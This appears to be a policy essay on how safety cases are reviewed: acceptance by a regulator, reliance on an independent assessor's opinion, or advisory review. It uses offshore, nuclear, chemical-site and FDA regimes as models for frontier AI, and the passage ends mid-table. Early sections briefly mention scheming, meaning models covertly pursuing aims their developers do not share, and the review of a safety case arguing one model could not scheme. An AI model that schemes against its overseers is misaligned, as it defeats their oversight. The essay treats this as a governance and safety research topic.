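# Regulator acceptance, independent opinion or advice: what the review of a safety case should decide, and which suits frontier AI

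## What does the review of a safety case decide?

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator, the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for its safety, normally prepares it before a major decision such as opening a plant. The method entered British nuclear regulation in 1965 and has since spread to offshore oil, railways, military aircraft and healthcare (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In the last few years, researchers, governments and companies have begun working on safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

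An operator has an incentive to find its own safety case convincing, so someone else usually reviews it. Reviews differ in what they decide. A regulator may have to accept the case before operation begins, an independent assessor may give an opinion that the operator then relies on, or a reviewer may offer advice that nobody has to follow. Which of these suits frontier AI is an open question. It is hard to answer because few people are qualified to review such cases and the models change within months.

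### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the claim that the operator has to establish, for instance that a risk stays below some threshold. The evidence is whatever supports that claim, such as test results, calculations and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough, and the scope is the set of conditions under which the conclusion holds. The reader presumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument persuades them otherwise. Good test results or a checklist of good practice are therefore not enough to make a safety case.

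An oil platform has a temporary refuge where the crew shelters from fire and smoke. *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, summarises guidance on what the operator should show. The claim is that the refuge will stay unimpaired long enough for people to take corrective action or plan an evacuation. The evidence might be a calculation that the air will stay breathable for two hours, based on how fast smoke and toxic gas would leak in, and evacuation drills in which the crew needed one hour. The argument is that two hours is longer than one, and that the comparison is valid because the doors will be shut, the ventilation dampers will close and the real fire will be no worse than the modelled one. Safety engineers call a specific doubt, such as that a damper will fail to close, a defeater,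 because it undermines a step in the argument if it turns out to be true.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI system that anyone with a free online account can use. The claim is that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The argument is an "inability argument": the model could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried, because its capabilities fall short of a set of red lines. The evidence consists of the developer's own capability tests, a report by outside testers who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and a record of the experts who helped decide where the red lines lie. The scope includes an expiry condition. The case leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some further training. Once that margin is used up, the developer must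 write a new case.

The two examples have the same parts but rely on them to very different degrees. In the refuge example, a few steps of physics connect the evidence to the claim. No test of an AI model measures a probability of one in ten million a year, so the AI case depends almost entirely on the reasoning that leads from "it failed these tests" to "it cannot kill a thousand people". That reasoning is the hardest part of the case, and a reviewer who only reran the tests would not examine it. Buhl and colleagues offer the AI sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

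### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

Regulatory acceptance became the model for offshore oil because of the Piper Alpha accident. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and a chain of fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform run by Occidental, and killed 167 men. Condensate, a light liquid hydrocarbon, had leaked in the gas compression module. The explosion knocked out the main power supply and the control room (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). The government appointed the judge Lord Cullen to hold a public inquiry, and he reported in November 1990.

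Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, contains energy secretary John Wakeham's summary of Cullen's report on the day it was published. Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control. Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions of the company. In Cullen's view, the system had neglected any proper audit of how Occidental managed safety.

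His remedy was to make operators submit their own comprehensive safety assessment as a safety case. No new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its case, and operators of existing platforms should submit theirs as soon as practicable. The government accepted his conclusions at once and moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. New regulations, made in November 1992, took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE. Operators of existing platforms had until the end of November 1995 to obtain acceptance. After that, running an installation without an accepted case was an offence, as the HSE inspector Baily explained in *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (1996).

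Formal acceptance went further than the law for onshore chemical plants, whose operators already sent safety reports to the regulator. Barrell, the head of HSE's offshore division, defended the difference in 1992 in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. He pointed out that onshore reports only had to give information, whereas offshore operators had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate. He argued that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then neither accept nor reject it, and that offshore workers deserved the extra assurance because they were isolated and exposed. A demand for proof does imply that somebody judges the proof, but the judge need not be a regulator and the judgement need not come before operation, and other industries have arranged things differently.

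### Three outcomes and five questions

Regulator acceptance, independent opinion and advice differ in who decides, whether operation may begin without a favourable result, what the reviewer must state, what the operator must do in response, and whether anyone can withdraw the result.

Acceptance is a formal decision by a regulator that the law requires before operation can begin or continue. In Britain, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) govern it. The operator of a production platform must normally submit the safety case at least six months before starting up and may not start until the authority has accepted it. For oil and gas, the authority is HSE acting jointly with the Secretary of State. The operator must provide any further information or changes that the authority asks for before it accepts the case. After acceptance,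 the operator must follow the procedures described in the case or face prosecution. The authority can direct a revision, giving its reasons, and can suspend the case if the revision does not satisfy it. If the case is suspended, the platform must stop operating. The operator may appeal, but the decision stands in the meantime.

A relied-on opinion is a written judgement by an independent assessor on which someone else bases a decision. European railways use such opinions for significant changes to the system, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). The company proposing the change assesses its risks, and the assessor examines both that risk assessment, which serves as a safety case although it isn't called one, and how the company carried it out. The assessor then delivers a report, and the company itself grants the change "safety acceptance"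 on the basis of that report. The company also usually appoints the assessor, who may belong to its own organisation if sufficiently independent. Where no national rule applies, the company decides whether a change that affects safety is significant enough to need assessment. Its discretion is checked partly by the requirement that assessors have accreditation or official recognition, and a recognised assessor who no longer meets the criteria can lose that recognition.

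An advisory review is not binding, though someone may have promised to respond to it. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers do not share. Outside reviewers found important gaps in the case, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) attributes those gaps more to the state of the field than to the company.

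| | Acceptance | Relied-on opinion | Advisory review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A regulator | The operator, a buyer or a regulator, on the strength of the assessor's judgement | The operator |
| May operation begin without a favourable result? | No | It depends on the law or contract; whoever relies on the opinion makes the decision | Yes |
| What must the reviewer state? | Whether it accepts the case, with reasons for any revision or suspension it orders | A judgement, based on evidence, of whether the system meets its safety requirements | Whatever the reviewer and operator have agreed, usually findings and recommendations |
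| What must the operator do in reply? | Supply information, make changes, then follow the accepted case | Take the opinion into its own decision and answer for that decision | Nothing, unless it has undertaken to respond |
| Can anyone withdraw the result? | Yes; the regulator can suspend the case and operation stops | The assessor can, if the terms of engagement allow; the relying party must then think again | The reviewer can retract its findings, without legal effect |
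| Example | British offshore platforms | Significant changes to European railways | The outside review of Google DeepMind's case |

Few real systems use only one of acceptance, independent opinion and advice. The 2015 offshore regulations contain elements of all three. Early on, the operator sends the authority a description of the planned design, and the authority replies with any comments it wants the operator to take into account in the safety case. Throughout the platform's life, an independent verifier examines the equipment on which safety depends and reports to the operator, who must consider those reports before declaring to the authority that the equipment and its maintenance are suitable. The verifier's opinion therefore feeds into the authority's acceptance. For work on wells, the authority has an objection power. The operator gives notice, 21 days ahead for drilling, and may go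 ahead unless the authority objects, so the authority can stop an operation without having to approve each one first. Railways also mix the roles, since for certain changes a company may choose the national safety authority as its assessor, where the authority offers that service.

The table describes the force of a review, meaning what its result compels people to do. Force cannot make up for a reviewer's failure to notice flaws in the argument. The inspectors who visited Piper Alpha had legal powers, yet Hansard records the opposition spokesman Frank Dobson quoting Cullen in the Commons as calling their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". By Dobson's figures, the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster, and nine of the 46 posts in its safety section were empty. Wakeham, the minister, answered that the number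 of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. He also said that Cullen had not faulted inspection "in its own terms", but even on that account the inspectors had been checking the wrong things.

It is also hard to judge quality from the record of decisions. HSE assessed 225 cases for existing installations before the 1995 deadline and refused none. The inspectors may have been lenient, but Baily, who worked on the assessments, says that HSE accepted many cases only after operators had committed to major improvements, sometimes following long discussion. He also concedes that much of the promised work was unfinished when HSE accepted the cases, and that companies were tempted to treat acceptance as the end of the project. HSE's power to refuse a case helped it obtain these commitments, but their value depended on inspectors later checking that operators had done the work.

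### Why safety cases came to frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases as an alternative to detailed rules. Experts are not confident about which precise measures would make a frontier model safe, and a rule written today may be out of date before anyone can amend it. With a safety case, the developer chooses the methods and must show that they suffice, which makes sense if the developer knows far more about the system than the regulator does. Only a handful of well-funded companies would bear the cost. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledged that review relies on judgement, so a weak case may get through, and that a regulator that no longer writes rules may come to depend on the industry for its expertise. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. The proposal left the outcome of review open. A government could collect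 the cases purely to learn from them, with no power to restrict deployment; require approval before granting a licence, as nuclear regulators do; or consult a case afterwards to judge whether a developer had been negligent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has since argued for something closer to an opinion that outsiders can rely on, published by auditors who have seen confidential information.

The current debate is largely about what an AI safety case should contain. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, complain that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. They say most AI safety cases justify releasing a finished model because tests found nothing bad. Aerospace engineers argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to decisions made throughout its design that reduce the chance of harm, not just to tests in which it didn't crash.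 A case that begins only at release risks becoming "paper safety", a document that merely justifies what the company had already decided to do.

Feakins and colleagues instead start from hazards and follow them through the life of the system. Their two examples are a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that appears to share its developers' aims but has others. For each they ask for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For the weapons hazard, a developer might filter dangerous material out of the training data and later add safeguards against harmful requests. The example draws its evidence from published research, so it does not show that any developer could complete such a case for a real model. They also acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues had briefly discussed safety over a system's whole life. If their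 criticism is right, it bears on the timing of review as much as on the contents of the document. A reviewer who first sees the argument when the model is ready for release can still object to the release, but can no longer influence the choice of training data. The offshore regulator, by contrast, comments on the design of a platform before the safety case exists.

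## How does a regulator accept a safety case, and what does acceptance mean?

Australia's offshore regulator also comments on a design before it receives the safety case. The National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA) regulates safety on oil, gas and carbon storage facilities in federal waters. It publishes both its procedure and its decision figures, so a reader can follow a single case, say for a new gas platform, from first contact to the possible loss of acceptance. NOPSEMA's assessors apply its *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025) to every new and revised case.

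### Before the assessment begins

The company that will run the platform first has to register as its operator, because only the registered operator may submit the safety case. NOPSEMA registers a company only if it has, or will have, day-to-day control of the platform, so a consultant or a parent company that won't run the platform cannot submit the case.

Next comes the design notification, a step the Australian Government (2024) introduced when it rewrote the offshore safety regulations. The company describes the design, the choices it has made and the reasons for them, and NOPSEMA comments on anything critical to safety. According to NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025), a guide for operators, a good time to submit the notification is after the company has chosen a concept but before it has done much detailed engineering. If details are still provisional, the company describes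 the options and how it will choose between them.

Before submission, the operator must also involve the platform's workers in developing the case and keep documents to prove it. It must agree with NOPSEMA on the scope of "validation", a written statement by an independent engineer or firm that the platform has the equipment needed to protect the people on it. NOPSEMA will not take the submission without an agreed scope.

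When the case arrives, NOPSEMA does a pre-assessment, a clerical check that the sender is the registered operator, the legal basis of the submission is clear and the validation scope is settled. A case that fails this check may go back to the operator, or its assessment may start late.

### What the assessors examine

Assessors generally assume that the information in the safety case is correct. If an operator calculates that the air in a refuge will stay breathable for two hours, assessors ask whether two hours is enough for the evacuation plan, but they do not normally measure the leaks themselves. They judge the case mainly on the documents, although NOPSEMA may also take into account other relevant information that is current and correct.

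Assessors first check that every case suits the facility and its planned activities and contains everything the regulations require. They then examine a fixed set of requirements in detail. The case must identify which control measures are critical to safety. It must give evidence that the operator has found every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and severe each accident would be, and identified the controls needed to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The safety management system must be comprehensive, and workers must have had a real part in developing the case.

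NOPSEMA acknowledges that a safety case for a large platform is too long to examine every part closely. For a new case or a five-yearly revision, its assessors choose at least three topics to study in detail. Where possible, at least two of these are specific major accidents, such as a well blowout or a fire in the gas compressors. The assessors choose topics based on the level of risk, the uncertainty, any novel technology and the findings of earlier inspections. For each topic, they follow the argument from the hazard to the controls. They could miss a serious flaw in a topic they did not choose.

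Validation partly makes up for the assumption that the operator's information is correct, because someone outside the company looks at the physical design. NOPSEMA's *The safety case in context* (2022) explains that validation covers plant, equipment and control systems but not procedures. A validator might therefore confirm that a fire pump is suitable without considering whether the crew will test it every week. NOPSEMA's policy is to ask for validation of all new facilities and significant changes, although NOPSEMA and the operator can agree that a particular change needs none. If no adequate validation has arrived within 60 days of the end of the assessment, NOPSEMA will ordinarily reject the case.

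NOPSEMA may ask the operator for more written information, but it normally limits itself to two requests for a new case and one for a revision. It must give the operator at least 30 days to answer each request on a new case, and at least 10 days on a revision. Whatever the operator sends by the deadline becomes part of the safety case. An assessor who wants to make another request must record the reasons. NOPSEMA considers that an operator who has not supplied what is missing after two requests probably cannot supply it. The limit also stops the regulator from gradually writing the case through its questions.

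### Refusal, conditions and resubmission

NOPSEMA has 90 days to respond to a new safety case and 30 days to respond to a revised one. It can accept the case, reject it, accept it for only some stages of the platform's life, or accept it with conditions. It can also tell the operator that it is unable to decide in time and propose a timetable, so the deadline does not guarantee a decision.

The regulations allow NOPSEMA to accept a safety case with conditions, but it avoids doing so. If an assessor cannot accept a case without conditions, NOPSEMA takes this as a sign that the case is poor and prefers to refuse it. A conditional acceptance requires exceptional circumstances and the chief executive's agreement. Assessors should also prefer refusing a case within the time limit to requesting more information. This policy makes the operator responsible for fixing the case, and NOPSEMA does not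 have to enforce outstanding commitments after the platform has started up.

An operator can still make promises in the safety case. NOPSEMA observes that preparing a case often reveals gaps, which operators then plan to close. If the argument depends on those improvements, the operator has to carry them out. Once NOPSEMA has accepted the case, working contrary to it is an offence.

Before NOPSEMA finally refuses a case, the operator gets a reasonable opportunity to change and resubmit it, and NOPSEMA takes "reasonable" to mean 180 days at most. Resubmission restarts the 90-day period. A new case that fails at first could therefore take 90 days, then 180, then another 90, almost a year, without anyone exceeding a limit. If the resubmitted case still falls short, NOPSEMA must reject it. The operator can then submit a new case.

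Refusing a revision has a milder effect because the previously accepted case stays in force. The platform can keep operating as before but cannot make the proposed change. But NOPSEMA must consider whether the problem that led to the refusal also undermines the existing case.

### Keeping a case in force

Once the regulator accepts the case, the operator may carry out only the activities it covers. Operating without a case in force, or contrary to it, is a strict liability offence, so a prosecutor does not have to prove intent.

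The operator must submit a revision when the facility or the knowledge behind the case changes enough. The triggers include:

- technical knowledge behind the case that has become outdated;
- a modification, or a new activity, that the case does not cover;
- a series of small modifications that together would change the risk of a major accident significantly;
- the loss or removal of a control that is critical to safety;
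- a significant increase in risk to people at or near the facility.

NOPSEMA can also request a revision, giving its reasons. The operator must submit a revision every five years regardless of any others it has made, and this revision must take account of new knowledge and the ageing of the facility.

Operators handle smaller changes through their own change procedures, and NOPSEMA does not review them individually. NOPSEMA's example is turning a little-used storeroom into a gym, which would not usually need a revised safety case. Its guide also describes a fatal accident in which a crane's hoist motor failed while lowering a 50-tonne load. A week earlier, someone had replaced the motor with one that looked very similar but had different torque characteristics. A like-for-like replacement would not have needed a revised safety case, so safety depended on the operator noticing the difference.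 Any system that requires review only for material changes, meaning those that may invalidate the existing case, relies on the operator to recognise them.

NOPSEMA assesses only one submission per safety case at a time. If an operator sends a second revision while the first is pending, NOPSEMA replies that it cannot decide yet and, if possible, proposes a timetable. In an emergency, it can consent to work that departs from the accepted case if the work creates no significant new risk. It reserves this consent for extraordinary circumstances and will not give it to an operator who should have planned ahead.

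NOPSEMA may withdraw acceptance if the operator breaks its statutory safety duties, ignores an inspector's notice or fails to submit a required revision, or if NOPSEMA has rejected a revision. It must give at least 30 days' written notice and let the operator respond. After withdrawal, the operator has to make the facility safe and stop work. From 2016 to 2025, NOPSEMA issued only three notices of intent to withdraw acceptance. Over the same period it issued 11 requests for revised safety cases and 85 improvement notices on occupational health and safety, so it nearly always had a less drastic way to intervene.

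### How many cases NOPSEMA refuses

Refusal is a normal outcome in Australia. In 2025, NOPSEMA completed 14 assessments of new safety cases and accepted 86%, so two failed. It also completed 99 assessments of revisions (its annual tables give 94) and accepted 82%, so about 18 failed. Overall, it turned down roughly one case in six. By contrast, HSE refused none of the 225 cases for existing British installations in the 1990s, though it often obtained improvements before accepting them.

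The Australian refusal rate suggests that NOPSEMA follows its own policy of refusing weak cases, but it does not measure how good the assessments are. NOPSEMA's *Quarterly Data Tables* do not track a refused case to its next submission, so a refusal may have led to a safer platform or only to a better document. According to a note in the tables, acceptances include those with conditions.

Most review work concerns facilities that already have an accepted case. Over the ten years to 2025, operators submitted 138 new safety cases and 759 revisions, so a regulator that planned its staffing around first approvals alone would not have accounted for more than four-fifths of the submissions.

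In the first quarter of 2025, NOPSEMA notified operators on time in 97% of 29 safety case assessments. This figure measures the first formal notification, which under the regulations can be a notice that NOPSEMA needs more time, so it does not show how long operators waited for a final answer.

Besides assessing safety cases, NOPSEMA made 83 occupational health and safety inspections in 2025, some of which covered several facilities. Inspectors check that the operator is doing what its safety case describes, so inspections are the main test of the information that the assessors took on trust.

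The industry pays levies towards NOPSEMA's costs. According to NOPSEMA's *2024–25 Cost Effectiveness Report*, a 13% levy increase, more assessment work, higher interest earnings and extra government money contributed to an operating surplus of A$33.9 million that year. NOPSEMA also regulates wells and environmental protection, so its overall finances do not show how much it costs to assess one safety case.

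### How British offshore acceptance differs

The British procedure has a similar structure but allows more time for a new production platform and divides the work more formally. HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out who does what and by which day. An assessment manager reviews the case within about two weeks and returns it if it has little prospect of acceptance. Otherwise, the manager tells each specialist in writing what to examine. The specialists stay within that scope and do not have to reassess information that HSE has already accepted.

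Specialists raise any shortcomings as formal "assessment issues", and the operator answers each one. Inadequate answers go back to the operator. The assessment manager then combines the specialists' findings into a recommendation, which a more senior case manager approves, and a separate decision maker accepts or refuses the case. HSE has written procedures for disagreements between specialists and for finely balanced decisions. Finally, the operator revises the case to include the clarifications and changes it made during the assessment.

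| | Australia | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| New production platform | Response within 90 days | Decision planned by day 180 |
| New mobile drilling rig | Response within 90 days | Decision planned by day 90 |
| Material change to an accepted case | Response within 30 days | Decision planned by day 90 |
| More than one submission at once | NOPSEMA defers the later one | Not allowed for the same installation |
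| Every five years | The operator submits a revised case for acceptance | The operator reviews the case thoroughly and sends a summary |

In Britain, an accepted safety case lasts for the lifetime of the installation, and the five-yearly review is meant to give confidence that the case remains fundamentally sound, according to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*. In Australia, the operator has to obtain a new acceptance every five years and may be refused.

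HSE also finishes most assessments on time. In the first quarter of 2025–26, it completed 46 of the 52 assessments due, or 88%, against a target of 75%. These figures combine offshore cases with those for onshore chemical sites and gas, so offshore performance alone may be better or worse.

British inspectors have been more willing than NOPSEMA to accept a case with known shortcomings. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance for inspectors under the regulations that preceded those of 2015, sets out a legal adviser's view of what makes a case acceptable. If there is an apparent breach of safety law concerning major accidents, and it is not trivial, the case should contain a plan to correct it. The case must contain all the required facts, and its demonstrations must not be deficient. A demonstration is deficient if, for example, the operator's management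 system is unlikely to ensure compliance, or if weaknesses in identifying hazards undermine the decisions based on them. An older platform can therefore keep running while its operator upgrades it, but somebody has to check that the upgrades happen.

### Judging whether risk is low enough

Both countries require the operator to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British law this means the operator must adopt a further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The standard has no fixed numerical limit, so the assessor has to judge each case individually.

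Suppose that a platform has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a fire that would kill 20 people, and that an extra fire pump would halve that chance. Over 20 years, the pump would prevent 0.2 deaths on average (20 deaths × 0.0005 a year × 20 years). If preventing one death is valued at £2 million, the pump is worth £400,000. The operator should clearly buy it for £300,000 and clearly need not buy it for £20 million. At £1 million, the cost is two and a half times the benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the pump at that price, but under ALARP the operator would have to argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The result also depends on the one-in-1,000 estimate, which may be very uncertain.

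Assessors therefore look at how the operator reached its conclusion as well as any final figure. Under HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* (2006), the operator should identify the major hazards, evaluate the risks and explain how it dealt with uncertainty. It should then list possible further measures, analyse the benefit of each, decide which are reasonably practicable and show that it has adopted or will adopt them. An operator that considered only the measures it had already installed would not meet these principles, however low its estimate of the risk.

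Comparison with other companies makes the task easier. NOPSEMA warns that good industry practice will weigh heavily in deciding what is practicable. If most similar platforms have a certain type of gas detector, an operator without one will struggle to argue that it costs too much. Comparison works less well for a new technology, which may have little established practice to compare against.

From 2006, British operators no longer had to demonstrate in the safety case itself that major accident risks were ALARP, and the rules no longer specifically required quantified risk assessment. Instead, operators had to show that they would comply with safety law, which already contains the duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE insisted that this did not lower the standard, but the change gave assessors more freedom to decide whether a numerical estimate was useful in a particular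 case.

### Nuclear permissions and design assessment

British nuclear regulation divides the decision into stages. A company needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) before it can build or run a nuclear power station. The licence carries 36 standard conditions, including one on producing and assessing safety cases. Other conditions let ONR require the licensee to get permission before it moves from one stage to the next, for instance from construction to commissioning. The licensee supports each request with a safety case for that stage. ONR can therefore hold up a project before the company pours concrete or loads fuel, when changes are still comparatively cheap.

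A reactor company can also ask the regulators to examine a design before the design has a site or an operator. This Generic Design Assessment is voluntary, and the company pays the regulators' costs. If ONR is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation. The confirmation does not allow anyone to build the reactor. A future operator still needs a site licence and ONR's permission at each stage, and it must resolve the matters that ONR left open for a specific site.

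These assessments take years. The assessment of the EPR, the French-designed reactor now under construction at Hinkley Point C, ran from 2007 to December 2012. The UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, took from January 2017 to February 2022. Westinghouse's AP1000 also entered the process in 2007 but did not receive its confirmation until March 2017, partly because the company paused the work for more than two years while it waited for a British customer. A reactor design may stay in use for decades, so a five-year assessment can be worthwhile when several power stations use the design.

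ONR also issued interim confirmations for the EPR and the AP1000 in December 2011, along with lists of issues that the companies had to resolve before it would give full ones. NOPSEMA's reluctance to attach conditions would make little sense here, because an interim confirmation does not allow anyone to operate a reactor, whereas a conditional acceptance of an oil platform could let production begin with the problems unresolved.

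### What acceptance asserts

HSE told its inspectors that acceptance means the document contains, in the regulator's professional judgement, a reasoned case for health and safety. Acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". Where the regulations require an operator to "demonstrate" something, HSE interprets the word as "show" rather than "prove". It advised inspectors to use professional judgement instead of extensive scrutiny. The 2015 regulations still use the word "demonstrate".

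HSE also stated that accepting a case does not involve verifying what the operator has written. It therefore regarded an intentionally misleading case as a serious offence, because the acceptance would rest on false information. Independent verification of critical equipment is a separate duty.

In Australia, NOPSEMA must accept a safety case that is appropriate to the facility, contains what the regulations require and has any necessary validation. For a new production facility, the case must also follow a proper design notification. NOPSEMA cannot refuse a case that meets these criteria merely because it would have designed the platform differently. The criteria leave plenty of room for judgement, particularly over whether a case is "appropriate" and whether risks are ALARP. Acceptance is still a finding that the operator has met a legal standard, based on the information available, rather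 than a general verdict on safety or a guarantee against accidents.

### Does acceptance shift responsibility to the regulator?

One objection to regulatory acceptance is that it makes the regulator partly responsible for the system's safety. If an official approves a platform's safety case and the platform then explodes, the operator can say that it did what the official accepted.

The objection is legally weak. Australian law requires the operator to take all reasonably practicable steps to make the facility and the work on it safe. This duty is separate from the safety case and continues after NOPSEMA accepts the case. In NOPSEMA's words, "The operator owns the safety case." The regulator assesses the case, decides whether to accept it and inspects whether the operator follows it. Acceptance adds to the operator's obligations, because the promises in the case become enforceable. British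 law also leaves the operator responsible for controlling major accident risks.

An operator in court might still use acceptance as evidence that its precautions were reasonable. That argument would be weaker because the regulator relied on the operator's own information and may never have studied the relevant topic in detail. An operator that knew of a hazard and left it out of the safety case could hardly claim that the regulator had approved how it handled the hazard.

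The line between the regulator's responsibility and the company's is harder to draw when the regulator comments early on a design. NOPSEMA wants the design notification to bring the company and the regulator into "alignment" on important choices, but a company that changes its design to satisfy an official may come to feel that the official shares responsibility for the result. British guidance handled this by leaving the choice with the operator. Under the 2005 regulations, operators had to notify HSE early enough to take account of its comments, but did not have to agree with them. An operator that considered and rejected a comment might not have broken the rule, although HSE could later find the safety case unacceptable.

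The objection is stronger as a description of how companies behave. One example is the temptation Baily described to treat acceptance as the end of the project. The shortcomings HSE lists for offshore installations include failure to comply with the safety case, particularly late in an installation's life, and independent verification that often confirms only that the operator carried out its checks, not that the equipment is in good condition. Neither problem transfers any legal duty to the regulator, but both can leave a platform running on an accepted case that no longer describes it, which the regulator can discover only by inspecting the platform.

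## Can a regulator keep a veto without accepting every case?

If every safety case needs the regulator's acceptance, the regulator must reach a verdict on the sound ones as well as the bad ones. Britain's rules for onshore chemical sites and the US rules for trials of new drugs require less of the regulator. Under both, the regulator examines what the operator files and can stop the operation, but the operator does not need formal approval. If the regulator does not reply, a new chemical site has to wait, while a drug trial can start after 30 days.

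### Chemical sites: a reply, but no approval

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), or COMAH, cover sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Operators of "upper tier" sites, which hold the most, must send a safety report to the competent authority. The competent authority is HSE, or ONR at nuclear sites, working with the environmental regulator. According to HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, the authority must examine each report and give the operator its conclusions within a reasonable time, with no fixed number of days.

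Regulation 9, *Requirements relating to the preparation of safety reports*, requires the operator of a new site to send the authority a report before construction and again before operation. The operator cannot begin either stage until it has the authority's conclusions. It must also wait for them before making any modification that would change the site's inventory of dangerous substances.

The regulation does not require the conclusions to be favourable. An operator that receives a list of criticisms can go ahead unless the authority serves a notice prohibiting it. The authority must serve one if the operator's measures for preventing and limiting major accidents are "seriously deficient". In judging this, it must consider any serious failure by the operator to take action the authority had called for. It may also prohibit operation if the operator has missed the deadline for a required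 report. The notice must give reasons, and the operator can appeal to an employment tribunal.

COMAH therefore gives the authority less power over mediocre cases than acceptance would. The offshore regulator can refuse a case because its demonstrations are weak, whereas the onshore authority's duty to prohibit operation applies only when the safety measures themselves are seriously deficient. If a report is unconvincing but the site's measures are only slightly deficient, the authority can criticise the report and follow up through inspections, but the plant may run in the meantime.

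Existing sites can keep operating while the authority reads their reports. When the 2015 regulations replaced the earlier ones, these sites had to send their reports by set deadlines. An existing site that comes under the rules later has two years to send its report.

### Drug trials: 30 days to object

In the United States, the sponsor of a drug trial, usually a company or a university researcher, files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The IND partly resembles a safety case, since it must contain enough information for FDA to assess the risks to the people who will take the drug. It takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA clears the trial sooner or imposes a "clinical hold", an order that delays a planned trial or suspends a running one. The sponsor also needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee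 that reviews the ethics of research on people (Advarra, *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities*).

FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a hold. FDA can stop a first-stage trial if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the brochure that informs them about the drug is misleading. An example of an unreasonable risk is giving every volunteer the drug at the same time when it might cause a sudden severe reaction. FDA can also stop a trial if the application contains too little information to assess the risks. It has to act within 30 days, but the sponsor still has to supply the evidence, and FDA does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous.

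FDA has a heavier burden when it objects to a trial's scientific design. It can hold a later-stage trial on this ground only if the design is clearly unable to meet the trial's own objectives. FDA's 1987 *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explained that the agency set this high bar to prevent holds over trivial or easily corrected problems. For first-stage trials, FDA chose to review only safety, to avoid impeding innovation. It accepted that some poorly designed studies would go ahead as a result, but thought they would be rare and that the safety review would protect participants.

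FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for staff at its drug centre, describes how they use the 30 days. Specialists in each discipline review the application, and anyone who recommends a hold should put the reasons on file by day 30. Reviewers who see no need for a hold have until day 60 to finish their written reviews, so a trial may begin before those reviews are finished. The head of the review division makes the decision and cannot delegate it further. Staff try to resolve the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. FDA can impose the hold by telephone and then has another 30 days to send a written explanation.

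A hold reverses the default, so the sponsor may proceed only after FDA says so. FDA aims to answer within 30 days of receiving the sponsor's complete response, but if it misses that deadline, the trial stays stopped.

### How often FDA imposes a hold

Most trials go ahead. In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. The most common reasons for a hold concerned how the sponsor made the drug and controlled its quality. More than half of these 125 applications became active within a year.

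The hold rate varies a good deal. At FDA's separate centre for biological products, which handles gene therapies and vaccines among others, it fell from 26% in fiscal year 2021 to 22%, 13% and then 8.4% in the first three quarters of 2024. An FDA official credited earlier conversations with sponsors, new internal procedures and staff training, according to *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024), an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The number of holds at the drug centre reached 380 in fiscal year 2022, the most in 12 years, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*, though this count doesn't show whether the rate rose. A falling hold rate could mean better applications or more lenient reviewers.

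FDA can also act after a trial has started. In January 2026 it put two Regenxbio gene therapies on hold after one participant developed a brain tumour, BioWorld reported. This power covers far more trials than the initial review does. FDA's drug centre received 1,960 new applications in 2025 (*CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*), while 15,124 applications had some activity that year (*CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity*).

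### When the regulator is short of staff

| | If the regulator does not respond | Who has to act | Effect of a staff shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore platform, before acceptance | The operator waits | The operator must obtain acceptance | Sound and flawed projects both queue |
| New chemical site | The operator waits | The authority must send conclusions, and must prohibit operation to stop a bad site | New sites queue |
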